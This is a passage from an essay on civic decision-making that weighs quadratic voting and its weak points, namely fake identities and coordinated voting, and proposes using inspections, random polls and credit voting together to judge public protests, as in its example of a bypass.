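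If 250 people in the city mildly support the reservoir that would flood the village of 30 people, the village loses an ordinary vote by 250 to 30. With quadratic voting, each villager can spend all 100 credits on the reservoir and cast 10 votes, for a total of 300, while the city residents spend one credit each and cast 250. This discourages exaggeration, because a villager who spends everything here has nothing left for decisions about the school or the clinic. But someone who cares about only one decision will spend all her credits on it whether she stands to lose a garden or a house.

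Fake participants do more damage in quadratic voting than in an ordinary vote. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but if she creates ten identities and casts one vote from each, the same ten votes cost 10 credits. If each identity also has its own budget of 100 credits, she can cast 100 votes. In the reservoir vote, 30 fake accounts could cancel out the votes of the whole village.

Proof of personhood would make splitting harder, but real people can have nearly the same effect by cooperating. A villager's tenth vote costs her 19 credits, while a friend's first vote costs one. An organiser could ask thousands of members who don't care about the reservoir to cast one vote each, perhaps in return for help with a cause of their own. Quadratic voting therefore favours people who belong to large organisations. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank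 spending proposals. Every voter was a known legislator, so they didn't have to worry about fakes, as a country would.

### Using the channels together

If thousands of people protested against a new bypass, the administrator could first send inspectors to measure noise and pollution. If levels exceeded the legal limit at 40 homes, the residents would have a right to a remedy whatever anyone else thought. The administrator could then publish the findings and poll a random sample of the region, oversampling people who live beside the road. If the region had several projects to choose between, residents with credentials could use credits to show which mattered most to them.

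The results would be most useful when they disagreed. Suppose 20,000 people march, but inspectors find no unusual harm, and the poll finds that 2% of the region and few of the road's neighbours object. The administrator can keep the bypass without deciding whether the marchers were fake, so it avoids accusing real people. If the poll finds the same 2% but most of the neighbours are desperate, the march has drawn attention to a small group whose losses don't show in the regional figure.

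Each channel has gaps that the others only partly fill. Inspectors find the harms they know how to measure, so a new illness with no test might look like a false complaint for years. Polls miss people who aren't on the register, and quadratic voting excludes people who can't get a credential. All three can miss an undocumented worker made ill by an unfamiliar chemical, who may be afraid of the inspector, absent from the register and unable to get a credential.

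Protests also let people raise subjects that the administrator might not choose to inspect or ask about in its polls. To preserve this benefit, the administrator could promise a public answer, with reasons, to any grievance that attracted a modest amount of protest, and let an independent body order an inspection or a poll if the answer was poor. Organisers could still waste officials' time by faking enough protest to get an answer, but to change the policy they would need an inspection or a poll to support their case.
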